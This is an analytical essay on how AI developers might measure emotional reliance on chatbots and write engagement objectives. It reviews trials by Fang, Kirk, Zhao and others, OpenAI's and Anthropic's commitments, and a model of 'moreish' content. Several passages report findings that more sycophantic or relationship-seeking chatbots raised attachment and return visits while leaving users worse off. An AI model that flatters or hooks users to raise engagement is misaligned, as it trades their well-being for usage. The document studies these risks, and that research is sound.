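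This seems the better approach for product decisions, because the developer needs to know whether a new model makes more people lose sleep, stop seeing friends or fail to cut down when they try. Whether the student has a disorder matters to his doctor and perhaps his insurer. The skeptics' warning still applies, because people also lose sleep over novels and football. The developer would learn little from a raw count of sleepless users without a comparison group that used a different version or no assistant.

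### How many users show signs of emotional reliance

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) distinguishes healthy engagement from concerning patterns, such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. Based on actual use, the company estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

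ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025, and 0.15% of them is about 1.2 million people. In December 2026 it had 1.2 billion, so the same share would be 1.8 million, but the share may have changed. OpenAI warned that its figures could change substantially as its methods and users changed, and that later measurements might not be comparable.

The two percentages also suggest that most of these people's messages show no signs of attachment. If they send as many messages as the average user, about one in five shows such signs (0.03 divided by 0.15). If they send five times as many, it is one in 25. A reviewer who read a few of their messages at random could easily see only everyday requests, such as for recipes.

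A quarter of the young adults in Milton's sample said they felt dependent, about 170 times OpenAI's share. Both figures could be accurate, because Milton's participants were young, regular users who mostly seem to have meant practical reliance, while OpenAI looked for visible signs of emotional attachment. OpenAI's measure would exclude someone who depends heavily on ChatGPT but only asks it about homework, and might include a user who writes affectionately for fun.

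Phang and colleagues automated this kind of detection with 25 classifiers. Each gives a language model a question about a conversation, such as whether it hints at dependence on the chatbot for emotional support. Five broad classifiers screen the whole conversation, and the other 20 look for specific signs only if a relevant broad classifier has flagged it. The team analyzed only English conversations and checked each classifier against a small set of examples. They describe the results as statistics about patterns of use, not precise descriptions of individual interactions.

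One version labeled a conversation if any message triggered a classifier, which can mistake heavy use for dependence. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of messages, independently, it would mislabel about 10% of conversations with 10 messages (1 − 0.99^10) and 63% of those with 100 (1 − 0.99^100). Phang and colleagues recognized this bias and ran a separate analysis to adjust for it. A developer who flagged users after a single flagged conversation would have the same problem, because people who talk more would have more chances to be flagged by mistake.

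### Why most flags would be wrong

Emotional reliance is rare, so it would be hard to detect reliably even without that bias. OpenAI hasn't published the accuracy of its system, so take a hypothetical detector that flags 90% of the people who are emotionally reliant (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 99% of those who aren't (its specificity). Suppose a developer runs it on a million users, 0.15% of whom are reliant.

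| | Reliant | Not reliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags are correct, or about 12%. The detector wrongly flags just one in a hundred people who aren't reliant, but that group is so large that false flags outnumber true ones by more than seven to one. OpenAI makes the same point using a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

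The same detector's flags would be right much more often in a group where the problem is common. If 10% of a clinic's patients were emotionally reliant on a chatbot, about 91% of the flags would be right. A good result in a clinic therefore doesn't show that a tool is ready for the general public.

Running a second check on flagged users can help only if it makes different mistakes from the first. A second detector with the same accuracy and fully independent errors would leave about 1,215 true flags and 100 false ones, so 92% would be correct. Two language models reading the same chat are unlikely to be that independent. For example, both may flag a novelist who is writing love letters from a character to a robot. Asking users provides a different kind of evidence, though they may not recognize or admit a problem.

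Totals are more useful than individual flags because the developer can correct them for known error rates. In the example, 1.13% of users are flagged, though the true rate is 0.15%. Subtracting the 1% false-flag rate and dividing by 0.89 (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) gives the true rate. But this works only if the developer knows the error rates very precisely. If the developer assumed a specificity of 99% when it was really 98.9%, the correction would give 0.26%, nearly double the true rate.

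Changes over time are easier to detect, as long as the error rates stay the same. If the share of reliant users doubled to 0.3%, flags per million users would rise from 11,335 to 12,670. With a million users, that 12% increase would be far too large to be chance. A new fashion for romantic role-play could cause the same increase by adding false flags, so the developer would need to check a sample of the flags before blaming the model.

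For individuals, a flag can justify only a response that does little harm if the flag is wrong. An assistant might ask how someone's week has been or mention a friend the user talked about earlier, and most of the 9,985 people flagged by mistake would hardly notice. Marking their accounts as dependent or restricting what they can do would be much harder to defend, because the developer would be wrong about almost nine in ten of the people affected. The flag would also miss 150 people who are reliant, so the developer can't assume that an unflagged user is fine.

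## Estimating what chatbot use does to people

A developer can count its emotionally reliant users without knowing whether the product made them reliant. Some were already lonely and may have opened the app for that reason. Randomized trials can separate the two explanations, and researchers have used them to vary the topic of conversation, the chatbot's warmth and whether people use AI at all. None of the trials below randomly assigned people to more or fewer minutes a day with the same chatbot, although minutes are the easiest measure of use for a product team to count.

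### Four weeks of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports the trial in the OpenAI and MIT project. The researchers randomly assigned 981 adults to nine conditions and had them use ChatGPT daily for 28 days. The conditions combined three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice and a more expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal, or whatever the person liked). The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

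Participants spent an average of 5.32 minutes a day with ChatGPT over the four weeks. Those who spent more time each day ended the trial lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, and they socialized less.

This correlation is the trial's best-known result. Participants chose how many minutes to use the chatbot, so the correlation has the same weakness as therapy records in which clients choose their number of sessions. The paper's title calls the study a randomized controlled study, which can make the result look causal, but the researchers randomized only the version and the topic. They asked for at least five minutes a day, and most people stayed close to that minimum, so the correlation depends heavily on the few who went well beyond it. Those few may have had more free time or fewer people to talk to.

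What chance did decide seems to have mattered little. Fang and colleagues first reported some effects of voice and topic, but in their October 2025 revision none of the assigned conditions made a significant difference. Every group also used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether four weeks with it is better or worse than four weeks without. (Four of the eleven researchers worked at OpenAI, which had no obvious interest in finding that its heavier users fared worse.)

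Phang and colleagues report the same trial, so the two papers count as one experiment. They also ran an automated analysis of more than 4 million ChatGPT conversations, in which a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional signs. A trial of ordinary volunteers will include hardly any of these users. If 0.15% of users show heightened attachment, as OpenAI estimated, a representative group of 981 would contain one or two. The average result could look harmless even if ChatGPT were seriously harming them.

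### Turning a chatbot's warmth up and down

In a trial, Kirk and colleagues randomly varied relationship-seeking behavior, meaning a chatbot's attempts to build a social or emotional bond with the user. Relationship-seeking chatbots joked, claimed to have experiences of their own, confided in users more over time and showed interest in users' lives.

Kirk's team controlled the strength of this behavior with a steering vector, which is a list of numbers. A language model turns text into other long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through a series of layers before the model produces its next word. The team trained the vector on about 16,000 examples, each pairing a bond-seeking reply with a bond-avoiding one. Adding the vector to the activations at one layer of Llama-3.1-70B made bond-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it made them less likely.

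Before adding the vector, the researchers multiplied it by a strength, λ. Suppose the activations were only two numbers, (2.0, −1.0), and the vector were (0.4, 0.6). With λ = 0.5 the model would continue from (2.2, −0.7), and with λ = −1 from (1.6, −1.6). With λ = 0 it would behave as usual. The real activations and vector each contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler, but participants could have undone it by asking the chatbot to behave differently. When the team simulated such requests, models given only an instruction shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point. In a separate test, 297 people found the chatbot steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence.

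For the main trial, the team recruited 2,028 British adults who matched the census on age, gender and race. The team randomly assigned each person a chatbot at one of five strengths (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), which they talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. It also randomly assigned whether they discussed their own emotional lives or British policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a second survey about a month later.

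People rated the chatbot most engaging and likeable at a relationship-seeking strength of 0.5, and gave lower ratings at 1. Attachment followed a similar curve. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on the same scale, and the median 2025 model scored about 0.28. If a developer made such a model somewhat warmer, ratings and attachment would probably both rise, and a developer who looked only at ratings would have no reason to stop before 0.5.

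Relationship-seeking chatbots lost much of their advantage in ratings over time. In the first session, people found them (λ above zero) about 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than relationship-avoiding ones (λ below zero). By the twentieth session the gap had fallen by 62%, to about 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking chatbots dropped by 0.17 points per session while those of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people liking the relationship-avoiding chatbots better as they got used to them. A company that tests personalities in single sessions would therefore overestimate how much its users will value warmth a month later. Ratings of helpfulness did not differ between the two kinds of chatbot at any stage.

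Attachment was more lasting. Averaged over the month, people with relationship-seeking chatbots scored 6 points higher on sadness when the week's conversations ended and about 6 points higher on inclination to seek AI companionship in the future.

A test of behavior gave a less clear result. At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them the chance to say goodbye, for no extra pay. Although 44% did so, the rate didn't differ significantly between the warm and the reserved chatbots overall, partly because people with the coldest version said goodbye fairly often too. (About 16% of those who did felt worse about it afterward.)

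### What the 23% figure means

Kirk's team also fitted two trend lines for each participant, one for liking the chatbot and one for wanting it. The team used sadness at the end of each week as the sign of wanting.

| | Wanted it more over time | Wanted it less over time |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it more over time | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liked it less over time | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23.0% of participants who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less fit the pattern that addiction researchers worry about, but this isn't the share who became dependent. The grouping uses only whether each person's wanting and liking rose or fell, so a slight drop in liking counts the same as coming to dislike the chatbot. Sadness also rose mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. The 23.0% includes participants at all five strengths, even the coldest.

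Participants were randomly assigned to chatbots, so the difference between the groups estimates the effect of warmth. For every 23 people given a warm, relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a reserved, relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the worrying pattern. With the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that roughly 25% of people with warm chatbots showed it, compared with 21% of those with reserved ones. Most people who showed the pattern would therefore have done so even with a reserved chatbot. The evidence for a difference is also fairly weak, since the p-value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test and would be about 0.05 in the usual two-sided test.

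The difference was larger for people who had emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking chatbot, which is closer to how people use companion apps. About 27% of them showed the pattern, compared with about 18% of those who discussed policy with a reserved chatbot.

A developer should be careful about applying these numbers to its own model, because the reserved chatbots were deliberately colder than Llama's default. The comparison also partly reflects flattery. On a standard test, sycophancy rose from 36.9% at a strength of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. Perhaps people became attached to a chatbot that agreed with them, and a warm one willing to disagree would have had a different effect.

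After four weeks, warmth made no detectable difference to psychosocial health. Users of the warm and reserved versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 on social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out a large average benefit or harm over a month. People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm chatbot, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this advantage shrank over the sessions.

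Discussing their emotional lives left people with slightly worse emotional health than discussing policy did, by 0.06 standard deviations. To find out whether emotional conversations did harm or policy conversations did good, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had only one session. The emotional health of people who discussed their emotions was about the same as that of the single-session group, while people who discussed policy had better emotional health. The researchers therefore suggest that emotional conversations made people miss a benefit they could have had elsewhere. This is possible, but the comparison with the single-session group is weaker than the others because people were not randomly assigned to the different studies.

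### Asking users to stop

Zhao and colleagues ran a deactivation experiment with 625 people who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, 84.4% of whom used it most often for productivity. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services for 14 days in one group and for one day in the comparison group. Blocking the services briefly for the comparison group should reduce differences that come only from being in a study about giving something up.

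Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that stopped using AI for fourteen days than in the one-day group (p = 0.028). This is a small effect. If the groups had started out equally lonely, a random person from the fourteen-day group would be less lonely than a random person from the one-day group about 53% of the time. The fourteen-day group also met more people in person and felt more supported. Their working hours, emotional state and broader well-being didn't change significantly.

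The participants' own accounts suggest a reason. In 7.7% of the written reflections from the fourteen-day group, people described asking others for help they would have sought from AI, such as a recipe from a relative or ideas from a colleague. In 18.8%, they described seeking more contact generally. But in 42.3% they reported little or no change in their social lives, and in 8.8% they described worse or mixed interactions.

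Two weeks after the fourteen-day group could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. If AI use had been causing the loneliness directly, the benefit should have faded as people resumed using AI. The benefit may have lasted because people kept up contacts they had made in the meantime, or because they used AI less. Participants' own reports support the second explanation, but the usage records don't.

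The main result needs replication. Zhao's team chose the sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times the size of the one they found. Repeated surveys make the estimate more precise than that calculation suggests, but studies often overestimate effects much smaller than those they were designed to detect. Also, 26% of the one-day group missed the final survey, compared with 14% of the fourteen-day group, though a reanalysis that adjusted for dropout gave similar estimates.

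Participants also knew they were giving up AI, so some may have made a special effort to see friends. However, of the fourteen-day participants who finished, only 81% fully complied, which would tend to reduce the measured effect. Everyone had agreed beforehand to give up AI for $40 a week, so the trial probably missed the people who would find it hardest to stop.

### Asking people to start

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) studied the opposite question in a much larger trial. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, they asked a random group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. By the end, the first group was lonelier and less satisfied with life, had more depressive feelings and ate more dinners alone.

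The trial had 12,365 participants, according to the Fortune article *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). If they were split evenly and all finished, a difference of only about 0.04 standard deviations would be statistically significant. The direction of the effect is therefore well supported, but in a trial this large, a significant effect can still be too small to matter much to a typical person.

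The AI also may not have caused the harm. The treatment group had to talk about personal matters every day, and the comparison group had no equivalent task. Fréget told Osmonbekov that in some cases these conversations may "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination". If so, keeping a daily diary might have done some of the same harm.

The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a smaller trial in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing a one-sentence journal entry each day. Only those who texted a person became less lonely. The chatbot did no better or worse than the journal.

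The chatbot had one benefit. In a summary of the trial, Metko reports that negative mood fell in both the chatbot and human groups, compared with the journal group. Students could keep chatting for a week after the trial ended, and those with a human partner were more than twice as likely to do so. In this case, the option with the higher return rate had also helped more, though a human partner can also bring someone back by sending the first message.

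Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either texting with a companion chatbot or playing word games. They found no overall effect on social health or relationships, but the trial was too small to reliably detect an effect like Zhao's. With about 92 people in each group, the uncertainty is roughly ±0.3 standard deviations before any adjustment for starting scores, so a true effect of 0.1 in either direction would usually go undetected.

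### Trials in which chatbots helped

The best evidence that AI companions relieve loneliness comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), a series of studies described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI chatbot be your friend?* People felt significantly less lonely after one 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic chatbot, and the improvement was about as large as after talking to another person. A helpful chatbot without empathy had a small effect, and a deliberately useless one had none, so some of the benefit came from what the chatbot said and not just from having something to do. In another study, people talked to the friendly version every day for a week and again reported feeling less lonely.

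These results don't contradict the French trial, because the two measure loneliness over different periods. Someone can feel less lonely after each conversation and still be lonelier at the end of a month, if the conversations replace dinners with friends. A week is probably too short for much of that replacement to happen. Someone who has nobody to have dinner with may have little to replace, and the relief could be a clear gain.

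One study did find a longer benefit. According to PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, people who used Replika were less lonely than a comparison group after one, three and five months. The comparison group had mental health education and access to counseling. The Replika users followed a plan that included sharing their emotions regularly and completing psychological assessments, so the study is more like a test of a structured program than of an app people open whenever they want.

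Osmonbekov also mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness, but describes no comparison group, so some of them might have become less lonely without the chatbot.

### Following companion users for a year

Researchers can't randomly assign people to years of companionship with a chatbot, so they have followed people who chose it. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It extends *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, which five of the seven researchers published in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026. That earlier paper compared Character.AI users at a single time and found lower well-being among those who used the app for companionship. Because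 the two papers share researchers and an app, they don't independently confirm each other.

People who used the app more intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship a year later, even after the researchers accounted for how much each person had initially used it for companionship. This suggests that companionship use can develop from other kinds of use.

Intensity at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later, once the researchers accounted for starting well-being and current use. They found only indirect links. People one standard deviation higher in intensity at follow-up spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person, and those who spent one standard deviation more time with others scored about 0.14 standard deviations higher on well-being. Multiplying the two gives a very small indirect link of about −0.02 standard deviations.

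Even this small figure may not reflect an effect of the app. The researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, at the same time as well-being. Someone who became depressed, stopped seeing friends and then turned to Character.AI would produce the same pattern as someone whose chatbot use had replaced time with friends. About 63% of the original participants also didn't return, mostly because they had left the survey platform. Intensive users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues corrected for such differences statistically, but they acknowledge that they couldn't correct for differences they didn't measure.

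In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries repeatedly over 12 months, so they could better tell whether isolation or chatbot use came first. People who felt more emotionally isolated went on to use chatbots more for company. Those who increased such use felt more isolated four months later, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, less connected people also turned to chatbots more, but using chatbots did not significantly change how connected they were.

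Loneliness therefore seems likely to lead people to chatbots, but it is less certain that chatbots make them lonelier. The amount of use may also be a poor guide to how lonely a person is. *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* surveyed 404 regular companion users and explained about half of the variation in their loneliness, but the amount of use did not directly predict it.

### Comparing the doses

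The trials seem to disagree about loneliness partly because they varied different things and measured the outcome at different times.

| Trial | What chance decided | When loneliness or social health was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Type of chatbot for a 15-minute talk | Right after the talk | Less lonely with a friendly chatbot |
| UBC | AI friend, fellow student or journal | After 2 weeks | Less lonely only with a fellow student |
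| Guingrich and Graziano | Companion chatbot or word games | Over 3 weeks | No overall difference |
| Fang and colleagues | Voice or text, and topic | After 4 weeks | No significant difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | Strength of relationship-seeking behavior | After 4 weeks | No significant difference |
| Fréget and colleagues | Daily personal talks with AI or usual habits | After 4 weeks | Lonelier with daily talks |
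| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days or 1 day without AI | During the 2 weeks and 2 weeks later | Less lonely after 14 days without AI |

These results are causal, within the limits of each trial. The links with daily minutes in Fang's trial and years of use in Zhao's, and all the links in the companion surveys, are correlations, because people chose how much to use the chatbots.

The two large trials that compared more AI use with less, Fréget's and Zhao's, both found more loneliness with more use. They involved different countries and different kinds of use, and one added AI while the other took it away, so a single flaw is unlikely to explain both results. Kirk's trial doesn't contradict them, because it compared warm chatbots with cold ones, and even a cold chatbot can replace human contact, such as when someone asks it for a recipe instead of asking a relative. Making an assistant less affectionate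 may reduce attachment without restoring any of the human contact that the assistant replaces.

The trials' conflicting results on time spent are harder to reconcile. In Fang's trial, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day fared worse. If the time itself caused the harm, the heaviest users should have benefited most from stopping. But in Zhao's trial, the benefit of stopping was practically the same however long people said they used AI each day.

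The simplest explanation for Fang's correlation is that lonely people spend more time with chatbots, as Folk and Dunn found. This would produce the correlation even if an extra minute did no harm. Minutes may also be a poor measure of what AI use replaces. Ana, the bookkeeper, might spend 15 minutes a day asking an assistant five questions that she used to ask the colleague at the next desk. A programmer who works alone might spend two hours a day on code he would otherwise have written himself. If both stopped for two weeks, Ana would have five more conversations a day, while the programmer would only work more slowly.

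But Zhao's result doesn't prove that time spent with a chatbot is harmless. Participants estimated their own daily use, and errors in those estimates make a real relation harder to detect. The two trials also barely overlap in the amount of use, because everyone in Zhao's sample used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, while Fang's participants averaged about five minutes. Loneliness might rise with use up to a few minutes a day and then level off.

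In Zhao's trial, people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer became less lonely when they stopped using AI, relative to similar people in the one-day group (p = 0.021). Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, so removing it changes more of their day. But the trial didn't randomize how long people had held an account. People who signed up early may differ from later users in their jobs or social lives, and those differences could also affect how they spend two weeks without AI. To find out whether daily minutes or years of use matter, researchers would have to limit daily use at random among both new and long-standing users.

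## Writing the objective

No trial has shown how many minutes a day with an assistant are good for people, and even a reliable average would be wrong for many users. Developers still have to write an objective. The engineers who design rewards and choose between models then interpret it, and they will tend to read a vague word as whatever the most readily available metric measures.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

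Anthropic gives the most detailed guidance. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says Claude should be "engaging" only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friendship improves their lives, not because they feel compelled to. Claude should not encourage excessive engagement or reliance when this isn't in the person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone asks for a piece of code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve their own skills. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too.

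The comparison with a friend is helpful because a good friend doesn't invent reasons to keep you on the phone. But friends also have jobs, get tired and want to talk about their own problems, which helps keep a friendship from taking over someone's evenings. An assistant with a friend's kindness but without these limits could be more absorbing than any friend. Anthropic also doesn't define how much engagement is "excessive".

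In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. OpenAI therefore rejects time spent as a sign of success but keeps return frequency. A model could keep visits short and still bring people back eight times a day by giving short, pleasant answers.

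"What you came for" is also clearer in some cases than in others. One of OpenAI's examples is a person who wants to understand their lab results, a task that has an end. But it is hard to say when someone who opens ChatGPT for company has gotten what they came for.

OpenAI argues that its goals match its users' goals, because people who get real help will keep subscribing. This is plausible for work that people can check. But *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) describes a three-week trial in which Ibrahim and colleagues assigned people to more or less sycophantic chatbots. People with the more sycophantic chatbots became less satisfied with their in-person social contact and were more likely to return to the chatbot, so a developer that judged the chatbots by return visits would have picked the worse one.

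The third commitment is a section called "No other objectives" in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). The section has the highest level of authority, so neither users nor companies that build on the model can override it. In the version of October 27, 2025, the model may pursue only goals that follow from the Spec and from the instructions that apply under it. OpenAI lists forbidden goals, including revenue, selling upgrades and self-preservation. In its example, a user on the free plan who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the model should point out that the free plan may be enough. Time spent isn't on the list, but OpenAI presents the list as incomplete, and the general rule seems to cover engagement.

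OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes this section as a commitment to optimize responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". That phrase is not in the October section, so OpenAI either added it in a later version or was interpreting the general rule. The post doesn't define "non-beneficial". An evening spent talking through a breakup could be non-beneficial because the person regrets it the next morning, because ten minutes would have helped as much, or because it leaves the person lonelier by the end of the month even though it felt well spent. Without a set definition, a team that has raised session length can probably choose one that counts the extra time as beneficial.

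The rule also restricts only goals that the model adopts without instructions. A company that builds a companion app could instruct the model to keep people talking, and this might be allowed unless it conflicts with another part of the Spec, such as OpenAI's promise not to let its models be used for manipulation. OpenAI notes that the Spec describes the model and not the whole product, so it wouldn't necessarily cover a phone notification that invites people back.

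OpenAI has since reorganized the document around five values, which it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026). The model should stay faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, support human agency and act with care. None directly concerns how much people use the model. Human agency comes closest, since Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. By that standard, an assistant that reconciles Ana's accounts should leave her able to explain them.

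In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples are too obvious to help with difficult cases. For engagement, a difficult case would be a lonely adult who says that talking to ChatGPT is the best part of their day.

### How a well-meaning developer can misread behavior

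Even a developer that wants only to benefit its users can aim for the wrong amount of use. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a developer to a host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest may be hoping that the host will move it somewhere else. Refilling an empty salad bowl would probably be fine.

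Kleinberg and colleagues' mathematical model concerns online platforms that show people one item after another, such as videos. Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item, and with probability *p* it moves straight on to the next one. They call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay.

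The reflective self gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough. After each item, it still wants more with probability *q*, so it wants 1 / (1 − *q*) items on average. Each item also takes time that the person could have spent on something else, worth *W*. The average session length and the net benefit to the reflective self are then:

Session length = 1 / (1 − *q*) + *p* / (1 − *p*)

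Net benefit = (*v* − *W*) / (1 − *q*) − *pW* / (1 − *p*)

The first term in each formula covers the items the person wanted. The second covers the items they consumed after they'd had enough, which take time but bring no value. If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the platform.

Suppose *v* is 3, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8, so the person wants five items.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Average items consumed | Net benefit |
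|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (the person stays away) | 0 |

The platform observes only session length, the middle column. If it raises *p* from 0 to 0.8, sessions grow from five items to nine while the benefit falls from 10 to 6. If it instead leaves *p* at 0 and makes the content interesting enough that the reflective self wants nine items, sessions also grow to nine, but the benefit rises to 18. The platform therefore can't tell from session length whether the benefit rose or fell.

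Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform changes only moreishness, the level that produces the most use leaves the person with no net benefit. In this example, that level is about *p* = 0.91. If the platform raises it further, the person quits abruptly. A dashboard would show use growing steadily until some of the heaviest users suddenly stopped using the product.

Real users might not give even this late warning. In the model, the reflective self knows how long the impulsive self will stay, and doesn't visit when it isn't worthwhile. But a user who believes every night that they'll stop after ten minutes could keep coming back even though the visits make them worse off.

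Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximizing use comes close to maximizing benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable per item. When the most engaging content isn't the best, the engaging content is either more moreish or holds people's interest for longer while giving them less per item. Their example of the second case is someone who watches a string of poor videos about pairing earphones with a phone when one good video would have answered the question. Programming help is probably not very moreish, but a model that needs six attempts to fix a bug can also increase use while giving people less per attempt.

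Some moreishness can be good for people. If a language tutor makes practice more fun, each exercise may be both harder to resist and more useful. Suppose *v* in the example rises with moreishness and equals 3 + *p*. The benefit then grows from 10 to about 11.5 at *p* = 0.55 before falling. A developer that banned everything moreish would lose this gain.

Unlike a video feed, an assistant usually requires the user to write the next message, which gives the reflective self a chance to stop. In an extension of the model, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that having to choose the next item interrupts the impulsive self, but that previews of the options can trigger it again. Suggested follow-up questions could work like these previews. If an answer ends with three suggestions, each with an independent 20% chance of tempting the impulsive self, there is a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) that at least one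 will.

The model is theoretical and doesn't estimate how moreish any real product is. Its main lesson for a written objective is that a developer with good intentions and accurate usage data can still make people worse off. A promise to optimize for user benefit therefore means little unless the developer measures benefit by something other than use.

### One target for two people

Joan and Piotr, two invented users, talk to an assistant in the evening. Each gets a benefit of 10 ln(1 + *d*) from *d* minutes, where ln is the natural logarithm, so every extra minute adds less than the one before, much as extra sessions of therapy do. Each minute also subtracts 0.5 for Joan, who would otherwise watch television, and 2 for Piotr, who needs the sleep because his small child wakes at five.

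After *d* minutes, the next minute adds a benefit of about 10 / (1 + *d*), so each person should stop when this equals the cost of a minute. For a cost *c*, the best dose is 10 / *c* − 1 minutes, which is 19 minutes for Joan and 4 for Piotr. A developer that knew only the average cost, 1.25, would set a single target of 7 minutes.

| How the developer sets the dose | Joan's minutes | Joan's net benefit | Piotr's minutes | Piotr's net benefit |
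|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's best dose | 19 | 20.5 | 4 | 8.1 |
| One target from the average cost | 7 | 17.3 | 7 | 6.8 |
| One target from the average of the best doses | 11.5 | 19.5 | 11.5 | 2.3 |
| A cap of 4 minutes for everyone | 4 | 14.1 | 4 | 8.1 |
| As long as possible before the person would rather quit | about 90 | 0 | about 13 | 0 |

Seven minutes gives Joan and Piotr the largest combined benefit of any single number, but it is too short for Joan and too long for Piotr.

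Sorting users into types would help only if the developer could tell the types apart. If Piotr keeps talking on impulse for 19 minutes, his log looks the same as Joan's, but she is 20.5 points better off and he is 8 points worse off than if they had never opened the app. The harm to Piotr also varies by day, and on a Saturday, when his partner gets up with the child, 19 minutes might suit him too.

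### Six ways to write the objective

Maximizing use has the worst result in the table, because the developer keeps adding minutes until the assistant is worth nothing to either person. A cap limits the harm, but one low enough to protect Piotr removes almost a third of Joan's benefit, and one that suits Joan gives Piotr no protection. A cap also gives the developer no reason to make the permitted minutes useful.

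A developer could instead reward use only up to a point. For example, training could give a model credit if a user returns at least once in a week, but none for further visits that week. This removes the incentive to turn a weekly habit into an hourly one, but training would still reward the model for winning back people who have good reason to leave. Marek, who learned a breathing technique from an app and then stopped needing it, would count as a failure every week he didn't return.

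The fourth candidate is to maximize benefit subject to a limit on dependence. Unlike a penalty subtracted from the total, a strict limit can't be outweighed by gains elsewhere. Suppose one version of a model makes 990 people 2 points better off and 10 people 50 points worse off, for a total gain of 1,480. Another makes all 1,000 people 1 point better off, for a total gain of 1,000. The first version has the higher total, but a rule that no more than 5 people in 1,000 may suffer serious harm would exclude it, leaving the second. Ruan and colleagues propose safeguards of this kind, so that gains in one part of life or for one group can't hide unacceptable losses elsewhere.

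This objective is the closest to what a developer should want, but it is hard to put into practice. The developer has to measure both benefit and dependence, and decide how much harm is too much. The results also arrive weeks or months after a conversation, whereas training usually needs a score for each response. Ruan and colleagues say their framework, which covers well-being in general, isn't a ready-made reward function and that nobody has validated it in a field trial. A limit on dependence may therefore work better as a rule for choosing between finished models than as a reward signal.

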